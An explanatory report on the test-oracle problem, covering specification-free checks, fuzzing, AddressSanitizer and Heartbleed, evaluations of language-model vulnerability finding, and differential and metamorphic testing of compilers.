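# Checking AI outputs without a reference answer: which errors automatic checks catch and which need a specification

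## What a check can tell without knowing the right answer

Software testing consists of running a program on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Computers have become good at choosing inputs, but judging outputs is harder because someone or something has to decide whether each one is acceptable. Testers call whatever makes this decision a test oracle, or oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. The same problem now arises wherever people use language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems trained to produce text or code. A model can write a program or a proof in seconds, and the person who asked for it often has no correct version to compare it with.

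A check can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If a program is missing a bracket, the computer will not run it, so a check can detect the error without knowing what the program is for. But a program can also run and print the wrong number, and a check cannot detect that from the number alone. How much a check can find depends on the information it has besides the output.

### Oracles, specifications and kinds of error

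William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 694 publications. In a 1981 volume, quoted by the software tester Michael Bolton on DevelopSense, Howden described an oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". An oracle could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal account of the requirements.

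A specification is an explicit description, in formal notation or plain language, of what the output should be or do. A reference answer is a known correct output, or a trusted program that produces one, for comparison with the output being checked. Often a tester has only a partial specification, which determines some outputs or some relations between outputs but not others. The most common kind is a handful of tests. A specification-free check uses none of these, only rules that hold for nearly every program or text, such as "it must parse" or "it must not crash".

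Errors show up in different ways. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language or format, and a reader or parser can spot it without running anything. A static error breaks one of the other rules that a compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, enforces before the program starts. For example, the code might add a number to a word or use an undefined name. A runtime error appears when the program runs, and may make it crash, hang, or raise an exception, which is a signal that interrupts the normal run. With a logic error, the output is well formed and the run ends normally, but the result is not what the requester wanted.

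Oracles make errors of their own. An oracle that rejects a correct output raises a false alarm; one that accepts a wrong output misses an error. To define the two precisely, Barr and colleagues bring in a "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict and that nobody possesses except in trivial cases. An actual oracle D is sound if D accepts a behaviour only when G does:

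D(a) ⇒ G(a)

A sound oracle therefore misses nothing. D is complete if it accepts everything that G accepts:

G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A complete oracle raises no false alarms. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) already used the two words this way, and it gives an everyday example of each failure. An oracle whose expected value is 1⅓ will reject a program that prints 1.3334, even though the rounded figure may be good enough for the purpose. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs will miss errors in the others.

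Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) challenged testers' assumption that a reference answer would be available. Barr and colleagues quote her as saying that people write some programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* summarises her view that testers rely on partial knowledge in such cases. For example, a tester may not know what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but can immediately see that 7,000,000 is wrong.

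Kaner recalls that practitioners took little notice until 1998, when Doug Hoffman, a writer on test automation, made the related point at an industry conference that even a correct reference answer covers only part of what a program does. A program that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4 matches the reference, but something is badly wrong with it if it takes ten hours, fills up the memory, deletes a file or sends an unauthorised email. No tester can write down the entire state a computer should be in after a test, so every comparison leaves something out.

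Barr and colleagues sort the research from 1978 to 2012 into four classes by where the oracle's information comes from. Specified oracles (317 publications) compare behaviour with a formal specification. Derived oracles (245) use other information about the intended behaviour, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or records of past runs. Implicit oracles (76) detect faults that are obvious without any of this material, the standard example being a crash. Here, "specification-free checks" means implicit oracles. The remaining 56 publications are about reducing the work for people who have to judge behaviour because no automatic oracle exists.

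These counts measure researchers' attention. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry had neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles and checked results by hand. Work on human judges therefore tries to give people fewer and shorter tests, with inputs that resemble real data, because a person takes longer to judge what a program did with a nonsense string.

### Five versions of a median function

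Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, so the median of 1, 2, 9 is 2. A list of even length has two middle values, and the usual convention is to average them. The table shows five attempts at the function, each with one defect or supposed defect.

| Version | What happens | What brings it to light | Information needed |
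|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | The code does not parse | A parser | The grammar of the programming language |
| Type error | The code uses a fractional number as a position in the list | A compiler or type checker | The language's rules about types |
| Exception on an empty list | The run breaks off | A run on an empty list | The assumption that a function should not fail |
| Mean instead of median | 1, 2, 9 gives 4 | A comparison with the expected value 2 | That the task is the median |
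| Lower middle value | 1, 2, 4, 9 gives 2, where the usual convention gives 3 | A question to the requester | Which convention the requester wants |

The parser rejects the code with the missing bracket before it runs on any list. The type error comes from dividing the list's length by 2 to find the middle, which gives the nonexistent position 1.5 for a list of three elements. In a language that fixes types in advance, the compiler can reject this before the program runs. Python checks types during the run, so unless the programmer uses a separate type checker, the error appears as an exception at the first call. Whether an error is static or runtime therefore depends partly on the tools in use.

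A crash test that passes an empty list to a median function reports a fault if the function raises an exception. But an empty list has no median, so the requester may well want an exception, which is what Python's own statistics library raises. In that case, the report is a false alarm. A programmer could silence it by making the function return 0 for an empty list, but users of the function could then no longer distinguish "no data" from a true median of zero. That change would replace the wanted behaviour with a logic error that no crash test can detect.

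The version that returns the mean parses, has consistent types, finishes, and returns a number, so it passes every check so far. It also passes some checks that use knowledge of the task. Kaner describes a "constraint oracle", which looks for impossible values, such as an American ZIP code that doesn't have five or nine digits. Bolton gives a mathematical example on DevelopSense. He can tell that 4.2 is the wrong answer for the cosine of 72 without knowing the right one, because no cosine exceeds 1. Similarly, a median must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. For 1, 2, 9, this constraint rules out 40 but not the mean, which is 4.

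A single expected value, 2 for the list 1, 2, 9, is enough to catch a program that returns the mean instead of the median. Differential testing, which compares the output with that of a second program that should agree, would also catch it. So would a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs of related inputs (here, that changing the 9 to 900 must leave the median unchanged). Each of these checks adds information about medians. The choice of input matters too, since the list 1, 2, 3 has a mean and median of 2 and would not reveal the error. A regression oracle, a test that takes its expected value from the program's current output, would store the incorrect 4 as the expected value.

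This divide is familiar to programming teachers. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, note that researchers have studied automatic feedback on syntax errors extensively but have studied feedback on logic errors far less, which requires understanding what the program does. Their study covered 6,693 submissions from 215 students in an introductory Python course. For some failing submissions, a model received the problem description and the student's code and had to produce a test (an input and its expected output) that the code would fail.

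The student's code failed 66% of these tests and the reference solution passed them, as intended. Both programs failed another 24%, and the remaining 10% exposed no discrepancy. The researchers chose a small model for its low cost, so stronger models may do better, but the method of counting carries over. The model could propose expected answers from a plain-language description of the task, but Heickal and Lan needed the reference solution to find out which ones to trust.

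The lower middle value is different because more testing does not settle whether it is an error. This version agrees with the usual median on every list of odd length, but on 1, 2, 4, 9 it returns 2 where the usual convention gives 3. Comparing it with a trusted program does not help, because Python's standard library has one function for the ordinary median and another for the lower one. The request, "return the median", fits either. The lower value makes sense if the numbers are shoe sizes and the answer has to be a size in the list, but there are equally good reasons to want the average of the two middle values. Until the requester chooses, a tester can only guess whether 2 is correct.

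Barr and colleagues remark that, from a purely philosophical point of view, one could regard human oracles as both sound and complete, which would make correctness a subjective human assessment. This seems right for the choice between two medians if the human is the requester, but it is not true of people in general. People who lack the specification are in much the same position as a program that lacks it. The survey also describes an experiment in which Pastore, Mariani and Fraser paid strangers on an online platform to judge test outputs. This was feasible, but the strangers needed enough documentation of the code to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

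### The limit in symbols

An elementary argument shows why the mean cannot be checked without a specification. It needs only a few definitions, and it is not a published theorem.

A task t determines which outputs y are acceptable for each input x. Let A(t) be the set of pairs (x, y) that are acceptable under t. A check that receives the pair but no description of the task is a function c(x, y) that returns either accept or reject. Because c does not take t as an argument, it returns the same verdict for a given pair whatever the task is.

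The list 1, 2, 9 and the output 4 form a pair that belongs to A(mean) but not to A(median). If c accepts the pair, it misses an error whenever the requester wanted the median. If c rejects the pair, it raises a false alarm whenever the requester wanted the mean. Since c can only accept or reject, no version of c can give the right verdict in both cases.

The general form follows directly. Let K be the set of tasks that the requester might have in mind. Call c free of false alarms over K if it accepts every pair that is acceptable under at least one task in K. Then

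c(x, y) = reject ⇒ (x, y) ∉ A(t) for every t in K.

In words, such a check can reject only those outputs that are wrong for every task in the set. The most it can possibly reject is

R(K) = { (x, y) : (x, y) ∉ A(t) for every t in K }.

Adding a piece of specification rules out some of the tasks and leaves a smaller set K′. Every pair in R(K) is also in R(K′), because a pair that is wrong under every task in K is also wrong under every task in K′. So adding specification never shrinks the set of pairs the check can safely reject, and usually enlarges it.

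Suppose the set of tasks K contains the mean, the ordinary median and the lower median. For the list 1, 2, 4, 9, these give 4, 3 and 2, so the check can reject 5 but must accept 4. Adding a test that requires the answer 2 for the list 1, 2, 9 eliminates the mean. The check can then reject 4 for the list 1, 2, 4, 9, even though the test didn't mention that list. A test that requires 2 for the list 1, 2, 3 would have eliminated nothing, because all three tasks give 2. If the requester also specifies taking the lower of the two middle values, only the lower median remains, and a check that can compute it need not accept any wrong answers or reject any right ones.

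That one test settled the answer for a new list only because K held just three tasks. If K held every function from lists to numbers, the test would settle the answer only for 1, 2, 9, because K would include functions that return 2 for that list and any number for another list. When a few passing tests persuade a programmer that a function is right, the programmer is relying partly on a belief about which functions someone would plausibly have written.

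Staats and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their formal model of testing. In their notation, whether a program behaves correctly on a test is a relation between the test, the program and the specification, while an oracle is a relation between only the test and the program. People use the specification earlier, when they choose or construct the oracle. The argument about c applies to checks that somebody fixes before knowing the task, so it does not cover a script that compares the output with 2, which has the median built into it.

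Staats and colleagues also point out a gap in an earlier model by Gourlay, which required only that the oracle accept every correct program. An oracle that accepts every program, including incorrect ones, meets that requirement. A check that raises no false alarms can therefore still be useless, and its value depends on the size of R(K).

The argument also covers checks that see more than an input and an output, such as those that can read the source code, time the run or try a thousand inputs. If (x, y) stands for everything the check observes, the argument holds as long as some observation is acceptable for one task in K and not for another. Source code often contains hints about the task. A reviewer will notice if a function named "median" computes a mean, but the name is then a partial specification supplied with the code, and it may be the name that is wrong.

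Letting the check use randomness doesn't help either. Barr and colleagues allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. A sound and complete probabilistic oracle must accept a behaviour with probability above ½ + ε exactly when the behaviour is correct, where ε is a non-negligible margin. For the output 4, the probability would have to be above that threshold if the task is to compute the mean, and at or below it if the task is to compute the median, so no single probability works for both tasks.

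A more practical reply is to accept some false alarms. If 95 of every 100 people who request such a function want the median, a check that rejects 4 will be right 95 times, which may be an excellent trade-off. But the check then relies on statistics about what people request, which are also information about the task, and it is wrong for the five who wanted the mean.

### What a specification-free check rests on

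Barr and colleagues define an implicit oracle as one that requires neither knowledge of the program's field nor a formal specification, and that applies to nearly all programs. It relies on knowledge such as the fact that buffer overflows and segmentation faults, in which a program accesses memory it shouldn't, are "nearly always errors". They warn that implicit oracles are not universal, because behaviour that is abnormal for one system may be normal for another, or for the same system in a different context. Even a crash may be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes.

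Other checks also rely on some specification. A check for programs that never finish will wrongly flag a web server, which is meant to keep running. A check for excessive processor use needs a threshold, which depends on the system. Parsing depends on which grammar applies. For example, `print "hello"` is valid in Python 2 but a syntax error in Python 3. When a script checks that a model's reply parses in the format the user asked for, it relies on the user's choice of format as a specification, even if that choice expresses little of the user's purpose.

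Bolton writes on DevelopSense that an outcome is correct or incorrect only relative to some model, theory or principle. On that view, even a "specification-free" check relies on a specification, but it is one that nearly all programs share. Such a check treats K as more or less all the tasks that people set, and R(K) as the outputs that are wrong under practically every one of them. The designers of the language wrote part of the shared specification, in the grammar and the type rules, and the rest comes from custom, so a person who wants a particular program checked doesn't have to write one.

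That is why such checks take little work, and why they don't catch a program that returns the mean when the user asked for something else. Barr and colleagues point out that explicit specifications tend to relate particular inputs to particular outputs, whereas an implicit specification usually holds for all inputs. "Do not crash" applies to a list of three numbers, a list of three million and a file of random characters. A tester can therefore run a program on any number of arbitrary inputs without working out the expected answers.

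## Crash testing and the bugs that do not crash

Fuzzing is the standard way to test a program on large numbers of arbitrary inputs. A fuzzer repeatedly generates an input, such as a string of random characters or a valid file with a few bytes changed, runs the target program on it, and checks for a crash or a hang. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input so that a programmer can reproduce the failure. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each run reached, and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code.

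A fuzzer evaluates a program only while watching it run, using an implicit oracle, the rule that programs should not crash. What it can find therefore depends on which errors cause crashes and whether testers can make more errors do so.

### The first fuzzing study

Barton Miller assigned fuzzing as a project in his operating systems course in autumn 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin. The idea came from a storm, when one of the researchers who later published the study was working over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters into his commands, and he was surprised to see ordinary programs crash on them. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this systematically on 88 utilities, the standard programs that come with Unix, such as editors, compilers and mail programs. They fed the programs streams of 1,000 to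 100,000 random characters, some printable only and some including control characters. After each run, a script looked for a core file, the copy of a program's memory that Unix leaves after a crash.

The study covered seven versions of Unix, though on one of them the researchers tested only a single utility. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, had the lowest rate, with 12 failures among 49 utilities.

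Miller and his co-authors classified every run as "crash", "hang" or "succeed", and noted that "succeed" did not mean the output was correct. If the sorting utility had returned lines in the wrong order, they would have counted the run as a success. They called this "a coarse notion of correctness" and offered the method as a complement to other testing.

Even the coarse notion was open to dispute. In a message that McVoy (2022) quotes, the Unix pioneer Douglas McIlroy recalls that Dennis Ritchie had earlier fed a line of 2,000 characters to every program in a system folder. Many crashed, but nobody felt compelled to fix them because programmers told themselves that no real input looked like that. On this view, a crash on random characters is a false alarm. Miller and colleagues had several answers, including that people do sometimes type carelessly or open the wrong kind of file, and that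 one of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had let in the Internet worm of 1988. The Wisconsin group later repeated the exercise, and *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reported that every system they could compare had become more reliable, but that failure rates were still significant.

### Making a silent memory error stop the program

Many memory errors do not cause a crash. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which ordinarily do not check whether an address belongs to the data the programmer meant to access. Suppose a program reserves a buffer (a block of memory) with ten bytes, numbered 0 to 9, and then reads byte 10. That address probably holds other data from the same program, so the read succeeds and the program continues with a meaningless value.

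AddressSanitizer, a tool developed at Google (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*, 2012), makes the program stop at that read. It uses redzones, which are strips of forbidden memory between neighbouring objects, and shadow memory, a separate region that records which bytes the program may use. The compiler adds a check of the shadow memory before the program's reads and writes. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) explains redzones and shadow memory in plain terms.

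Each byte of shadow memory describes a group of eight ordinary bytes. The value 0 means that the program may use all eight, a value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k, and a negative value means that it may use none. The ten-byte buffer fills one whole group and two bytes of the next, so its shadow values are 0 and 2. For a small access in a partly usable group, the added check reports an error if

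(position in the group) + (number of bytes accessed) > k

where positions start at 0. Byte 9 of the buffer is at position 1 of the second group, and 1 + 1 is not greater than 2, so the program may read it. Byte 10 is at position 2, and 2 + 1 is greater than 2. The program stops there and prints a report that names the place in the code. The tool treats memory that the program has given back in a similar way: it marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse, so that a late access also causes a stop.

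Programs run 73% slower on average with these checks and use 3.4 times as much memory, which is usually acceptable in testing. With the checks on, a fuzzer that detects only crashes also finds errors it used to miss. Serebryany and colleagues counted more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

The tool still misses some errors. If a program has a 100-byte buffer next to a 1,000-byte one and reads position 500 of the first, the read may skip the redzone and fall inside the second buffer, where the tool treats it as valid. The shadow memory records only whether the program may use an address, not which data the programmer wanted, so the tool also can't detect when a program reads the wrong customer's record from a valid buffer.

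Serebryany and colleagues state that AddressSanitizer produces no false alarms, but they also describe several that they had to remove. In one, the compiler had merged two small reads into a larger one that crossed the end of an object, although the program never used the extra byte. Some low-level code also reads outside its own data on purpose. Programmers can add an annotation to switch off the check for such functions, which was necessary only once in Chromium. The annotation is a small piece of specification that marks the code as an exception to a rule nearly all other code follows. In Barr and colleagues' terms, AddressSanitizer comes close to being complete for memory errors, because what it rejects is almost always wrong, but it is not sound.

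### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that web servers use to encrypt their connections. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, contained an error that became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. An attacker could use it to extract parts of a server's memory (Boeck, 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*). Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* classifies it as a read past the end of a buffer, possible because the library did not properly validate one type of incoming message.

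The server could send private data in a reply and keep running. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes and hangs would have recorded that run as a success.

With AddressSanitizer on, the same read stops the program. Boeck found the bug again with a fairly simple fuzzing setup plus AddressSanitizer, knowing that the library contained something to find but not using knowledge of the bug's specifics. In Google's *Finding Heartbleed*, a practice exercise for its fuzzing service, the learner runs the fuzzer on the old library and waits for a report of a "heap-buffer-overflow" read. Serebryany and colleagues published AddressSanitizer in the same year that the faulty version of OpenSSL came out, so a check for this kind of error existed for most of the time that Heartbleed went unnoticed, but somebody still had to run it on that part of the library with a suitable input.

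### Memory bugs found by a language model

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a month that Anthropic spent searching for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can use. The researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. They gave it a program, its source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability and ran the program to test it. It finished with either no finding or a report that included a demonstration. A fresh run of the model then read the report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting.

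The team concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. They ranked this third among four reasons. The others were that critical software is mostly written in C and C++, that people have audited this software so often that the remaining bugs are a hard test for a model, and that the team had long experience with this kind of bug. They wrote that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Firefox, and all of them proved real.

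"Perfectly" is accurate only for false alarms, not for missed bugs. A stop by AddressSanitizer is very strong evidence of a memory error, but a run without a stop is weak evidence that there is none. The record of 112 out of 112 also doesn't show how often the model guessed correctly. If it suspected a thousand bugs and the tool confirmed 112, the tool would have filtered out the wrong guesses before anyone at Firefox saw them. The method makes false alarms rare, at least about whether a memory error occurred, because AddressSanitizer checks that instead of relying on the model's judgment.

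AddressSanitizer can establish that a program wrote outside its memory, but not whether the error matters. In FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, the model found a 16-year-old vulnerability of this kind that earlier fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. Carlini and colleagues judged that the bug was not critical, because an attacker would have trouble doing much with it. AddressSanitizer can't make that judgement because its shadow memory holds no information about what an attacker could do next.

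For severity, the team relied on professional human reviewers, who read 198 of the model's reports. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that the thousands of findings still awaiting review would hold up too.

### The later review

The next set of figures was less favourable on severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme through which partners use Mythos Preview, reports that the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

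Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that external firms reviewed 1,900 candidates and upheld 1,726, or 90.8%. Both numbers probably come from a dashboard in Anthropic's update that covers findings of every severity, since neither appears in the update's text. The Hacker News (2026) compared the 1,726 with the 6,202 high or critical candidates, which mixes findings of every severity with the high or critical group. The corresponding number for that group is 1,587.

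About 9% of the reviewed findings were therefore wrong, while the 112 Firefox reports had contained no errors. Anthropic does not break down the rejected findings by type, and the two sets come from different models and different software, so the difference cannot be confidently attributed to bugs that no tool can confirm. The 90.8% may also overstate the accuracy of the other 21,119 findings, which outside reviewers had not looked at. Echo, the security company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, warned that the 1,900 reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so reviewers may have seen the best candidates first. Anthropic's projection that the model was on track for nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as good as the reviewed ones.

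The model was less reliable at rating severity than at identifying real vulnerabilities. Of the 1,587 real vulnerabilities that it had rated high or critical, reviewers rated 493 lower. This is consistent with the 89% agreement reported in April, because a group with only high ratings will contain most of the model's overestimates and hardly any of its underestimates, which makes the ratings look worse than they would in a mixed group. But a maintainer who handles the highest-rated reports first will be working through this same group.

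Of the 27 findings that had entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the model had rated eight critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the affected maintainers. For Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, the maintainers lowered a critical rating to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Whether outsiders can get such a credential depends on how people install and run the software. The model lacked that information, which may not be in the source code.

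Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic withholds details until a fix is available, and at the time of the update maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected to having to take the company's word. Carlini and colleagues had anticipated the complaint by publishing hashes of some unreleased reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that will let readers confirm later that nobody has altered the text, but it does not show whether the bug is real.

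### Bugs without a signal

Suppose a file tool is allowed to return documents only from a folder called "public", but an unusual request makes it return a file from the folder "payroll". The tool reads memory only where it is allowed to, returns the file intact and exits normally. A fuzzer reports no error, even with AddressSanitizer, because the run breaks no rule that holds for nearly all programs, only one specific to this tool.

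A programmer who knows the rule can add a check that stops the program before it opens a file outside "public". A fuzzer can then search for violations as easily as for crashes. AddressSanitizer checks memory use in a similar way, but its rule comes from the language, so one tool can serve every project. The folder rule needs somebody who knows what the folder is for. For example, if the administrator has deliberately placed a link in "public" to a price list stored elsewhere, a strict version of the check will raise a false alarm.

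Carlini and colleagues similarly describe logic bugs as a gap between what the code does and what the specification or security model requires. They write that fuzzers cannot easily find these bugs because the program never does anything that is easy to recognise as forbidden. For the same reason, their team loses its near-perfect way of validating Mythos Preview's reports. They still claim that the model can reliably tell intended behaviour from actual behaviour. For example, they say it can recognise that a login function should admit only authorised users, and they report that it found several ways past login checks.

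The login example is plausible because almost everyone who writes a login function wants the same thing from it, so the model can supply that part of the specification from general knowledge. The payroll folder is harder, because the code alone may not show whether the owner meant to share a file. Carlini and colleagues give no error rate for the logic bugs, and maintainers had not yet patched any of the web application logic bugs the team had disclosed, so there is little evidence against which to check the claim of reliability.

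### Searching for logic bugs in a browser engine

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) provides more evidence from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 is an unusually good test case because Google fuzzes it continuously, so bugs that crash on random input tend not to last. A conventional fuzzer that Park and Yun ran for 72 hours found nothing.

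The AFuzz system starts from an old bug. One model-driven agent reads the bug report and works out the cause. A second looks for other places in the code where the same mistake might occur, and a third writes and runs test programs to see whether it does. In one case, the old bug was in a compiler inside V8 that stored a count in a 16-bit field. Such a field holds numbers only up to 65,535, so 65,537 is stored as 1. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, whose code looks quite different. A fuzzer that varies the old test program would have had little chance of finding the new bug, because triggering it requires input in another language.

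The third agent had to demonstrate a suspected bug before it counted as a find. It could do this by crashing V8, by making a debug assertion fail, or by showing that V8 had returned a value that the public JavaScript standard rules out. A debug assertion is a condition that V8's developers have written into the code and that special test versions of the program check as they run. A fourth agent then reran the demonstration and checked that it did not depend on switching off security features. A person then decided whether to report the bug, and Google's developers decided whether to accept it.

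Assertions and the standard are both specifications, so the search did not do without one. One of the reported bugs shows how the standard helps. On two types of processor, V8 rounded numbers by adding 0.5 and discarding the fraction. That method fails for the largest number that a computer can represent below 0.5, because the sum comes out as exactly 1, and the result is 1 where it should be 0. Nothing crashes, and only the standard's definition of rounding makes the answer wrong. (The next section deals with compilers that produce wrong code.)

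Crashes also needed interpretation. V8 has safeguards that deliberately end the program when they detect trouble, and AFuzz warned its agents that such a stop usually means the safeguard has worked. A plain crash test would have reported each of these stops as a bug.

In about a month, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 of 3,146 old bugs and reported 40 new ones. At the time of writing, Google had fixed 28 and confirmed two, seven were still under review, and three were duplicates of known bugs. Four of the bugs earned rewards totalling $35,000. The written explanations in the reports were also useful. Google's own fuzzers had found one of the duplicates a day earlier but had not explained what was going wrong, and a V8 developer thanked the researchers for doing so.

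Park and Yun compared three designs of the system at three levels of model effort, testing each combination on 100 old bugs. Across the nine runs they counted 38 true findings and 8 false alarms, so about one report in six was wrong, even though the agents had demonstrations. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the counts are small and some of the runs may have found the same bugs.

The old bugs also mattered. Park and Yun removed them, along with the agent that analyses them, and spent about the same money on an open-ended search instead. AFuzz then found one, one and no bugs at the three levels of effort, compared with three, two and four when it had the old bugs. An accepted bug report records something V8's developers regard as wrong, which gives information about what they want. A new project or a company's internal file tool may have no such reports and no public standard.

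Missed errors were much more common than false alarms. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found in these comparisons and ran the system five more times on the old bugs that had led to them. The best design found 15 of the 21 at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of 105 attempts over the five rounds, so a single run missed the new bug about two times in three.

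## Testing compilers by comparing programs that should agree

A compiler that crashes produces no program, so the user notices at once. But a compiler can also translate a correct program into one that runs normally and computes the wrong result. Developers call this kind of logic error in the compiler a wrong-code bug or a miscompilation. It is hard to trace because the wrong result appears in the user's program, and users will first look for a mistake in their own code.

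*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line example of a compiler bug. The function stores the numbers 1 and 255 and returns whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it into code that returned true. The function is small enough for a reader to see that this is wrong, but nobody knows what a random program thousands of lines long should output.

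### Random programs with one meaning

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates such random programs in C. Each program takes no input, performs a long series of calculations, and prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions, and compares the checksums. The C standard permits only one checksum for each program, so if the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one.

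In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They break the bugs down into crashes and miscompilations for GCC and LLVM, the open-source compilers they tested most.

| Compiler | Crashes | Wrong code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| LLVM | 136 | 66 | 202 |

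About a third of these 281 bugs were wrong-code bugs, which a test that checks only whether the compiler crashes would have missed. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed.

Yang and colleagues also compiled a million random programs with older and newer releases of GCC and LLVM. In LLVM, the crash rate and the wrong-code rate both fell by a factor of a thousand or more. Between GCC 3.0 and GCC 4.5, the crash rate fell from 9.1% to 0.0003%, but the wrong-code rate fell only from 0.042% to 0.0054%, so a sharp drop in crashes does not guarantee a similar drop in wrong code.

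### Why undefined behaviour causes false alarms

Comparing checksums works only if the program has a single correct result, and many C programs do not. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which are actions that leave a program with no defined meaning. One is adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer variable can hold.

Suppose a random program tests whether x + 1 is greater than x when x holds that largest number. One compiler might simplify the test to "true", as ordinary arithmetic suggests. Another might generate code that performs the addition, so the result wraps around to the smallest negative number and the test gives "false". The checksums differ, but neither compiler has violated the standard. Both outputs belong to A(t), the set of acceptable pairs defined earlier, so reporting a bug would be a false alarm.

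The standard also leaves 52 kinds of behaviour unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. A compiler may choose among several options in these cases, so two correct compilers can again disagree.

Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these cases. It replaces risky arithmetic with calls to functions that prevent overflow, and it keeps array positions within range. It also tracks where pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) may point, and discards any new piece of code that fails its safety checks. Even then, a correct program can print different results on machines with different integer sizes, so testers can compare only compilers that share such conventions.

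False alarms can also return after the test, when someone shortens the random program for a bug report. Compiler developers will ignore a report that consists of an enormous random program, but the automatic tools available to Yang and colleagues often introduced undefined behaviour as they removed code, so the researchers had to do part of the shortening by hand.

Yang and colleagues describe differential testing as needing no oracle for test results. As this report uses the term, the comparison is itself an oracle, and it relies on the C standard, a specification that they built into the program generator. They did not need to know the expected output of each program.

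Csmith misses bugs in features that it does not generate, including strings and floating-point numbers. It would also miss a bug that made every compiler print the same wrong checksum. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong checksum. They suggest that this is because most bugs occur while a compiler rewrites its internal form of the program, which differs widely between compilers. However, their observation can't rule out an error common to all the compilers, since it would not have shown up as a disagreement.

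### Related inputs instead of several compilers

A tester with only one program can sometimes compare its outputs with each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) reviews a method for doing this that dates from 1998. The tester runs the program on one input, derives a second input from it, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a metamorphic relation requires. Each metamorphic relation must be a necessary property of the function that the program is meant to compute.

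Their example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Checking an answer by listing every path is impractical, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the shortest path from b to a. If the program gives 40 for one and 43 for the other, it has a fault. If it gives 40 both times, it may still be wrong, since a program that printed 40 for every pair of points would always pass. On a road map with one-way streets, the two lengths can differ, so this check would produce false alarms.

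Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a relation that tests a single compiler. They take a program P and a set of inputs I, run P on those inputs, and record which statements never execute. Deleting some of these statements gives a new program, Q. The two programs may behave differently on other inputs, but

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

Le and colleagues call two programs, P and Q, equivalent modulo inputs if they should give the same output on every input in a set I. If the compiled version of Q gives a different output from P on an input in I, the compiler has a bug.

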